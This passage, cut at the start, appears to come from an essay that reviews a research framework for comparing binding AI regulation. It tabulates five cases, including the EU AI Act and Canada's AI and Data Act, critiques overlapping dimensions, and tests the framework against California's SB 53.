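- how they put it into practice, for example through standards and technical staff
- how far it aligns with international frameworks
- whether civil society and companies had a say in it
- whether it acts before deployment, after harm, or both
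- whether it targets a technology or particular applications

They then applied these dimensions to five early attempts at binding regulation. The table summarises the main differences as they stood in 2025.

| Case | Status | When it acts | What it targets | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | Mainly before deployment | Applications, with added rules for general-purpose models | Largely central, with a leading role for the AI Office on general-purpose models |
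| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Tests and reports before deployment, in a system that mostly acts after harm | Technology, especially models with very high training compute | Spread across existing agencies |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Stalled bill | Both before and after | Applications, with added rules for general-purpose models | Central, under a new commissioner |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Mainly before deployment | Technology | Highly central, under the internet regulator |
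| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate only | Mainly before deployment | Applications, with added rules for general-purpose models | A network of sector regulators |

The frame is useful for showing that two texts called "AI regulation" may have little in common. It also excludes voluntary guidance, which is a clear improvement on lists such as UNESCO's that mix non-binding texts with law.

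The rule about binding law is looser than it sounds. Only the European and Chinese texts were in force when the study came out. Two of the other three were bills that had not become law, and a president had already revoked the last. The researchers included the bills for what they would require if adopted, which is sensible for comparing legislative designs, but it means the comparison mainly shows how the five governments wanted to regulate AI.

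Some dimensions also overlap. Third-party audits come under enforcement but can also count under putting the law into practice. Liability is part of enforcement, while the right to sue is part of acting after harm. Two careful people could therefore record the same provision in different places, or one person could record it twice.

The researchers wanted only dimensions that people could assess without much discretion. Whether a law has been adopted is easy to check, but how much influence civil society had is much harder to judge. Of the 253 stakeholders that the government consulted on the Canadian bill, 216 (85%) were from business. This number is easy to record, but it doesn't show whose advice changed the text. The team met regularly to resolve differences in how its members rated the laws but did not publish an agreement statistic, so it is unclear whether another team would rate them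 the same way.

SB 53 would fit most of this frame easily. It is an adopted, newly written law that targets a technology, applies to industry, acts mainly before harm occurs and lets an existing official seek penalties. The frame clearly covers those penalties, which have no place in the MIT taxonomy. But none of the 11 dimensions covers whistleblower protection or public computing. Incident reports fit only loosely, because "continued reporting" means periodic updates, not reports triggered by an event. The researchers don't intend their dimensions to capture everything in a law. A catalogue could use them to classify the law as a whole and still need a separate list of the law's measures.
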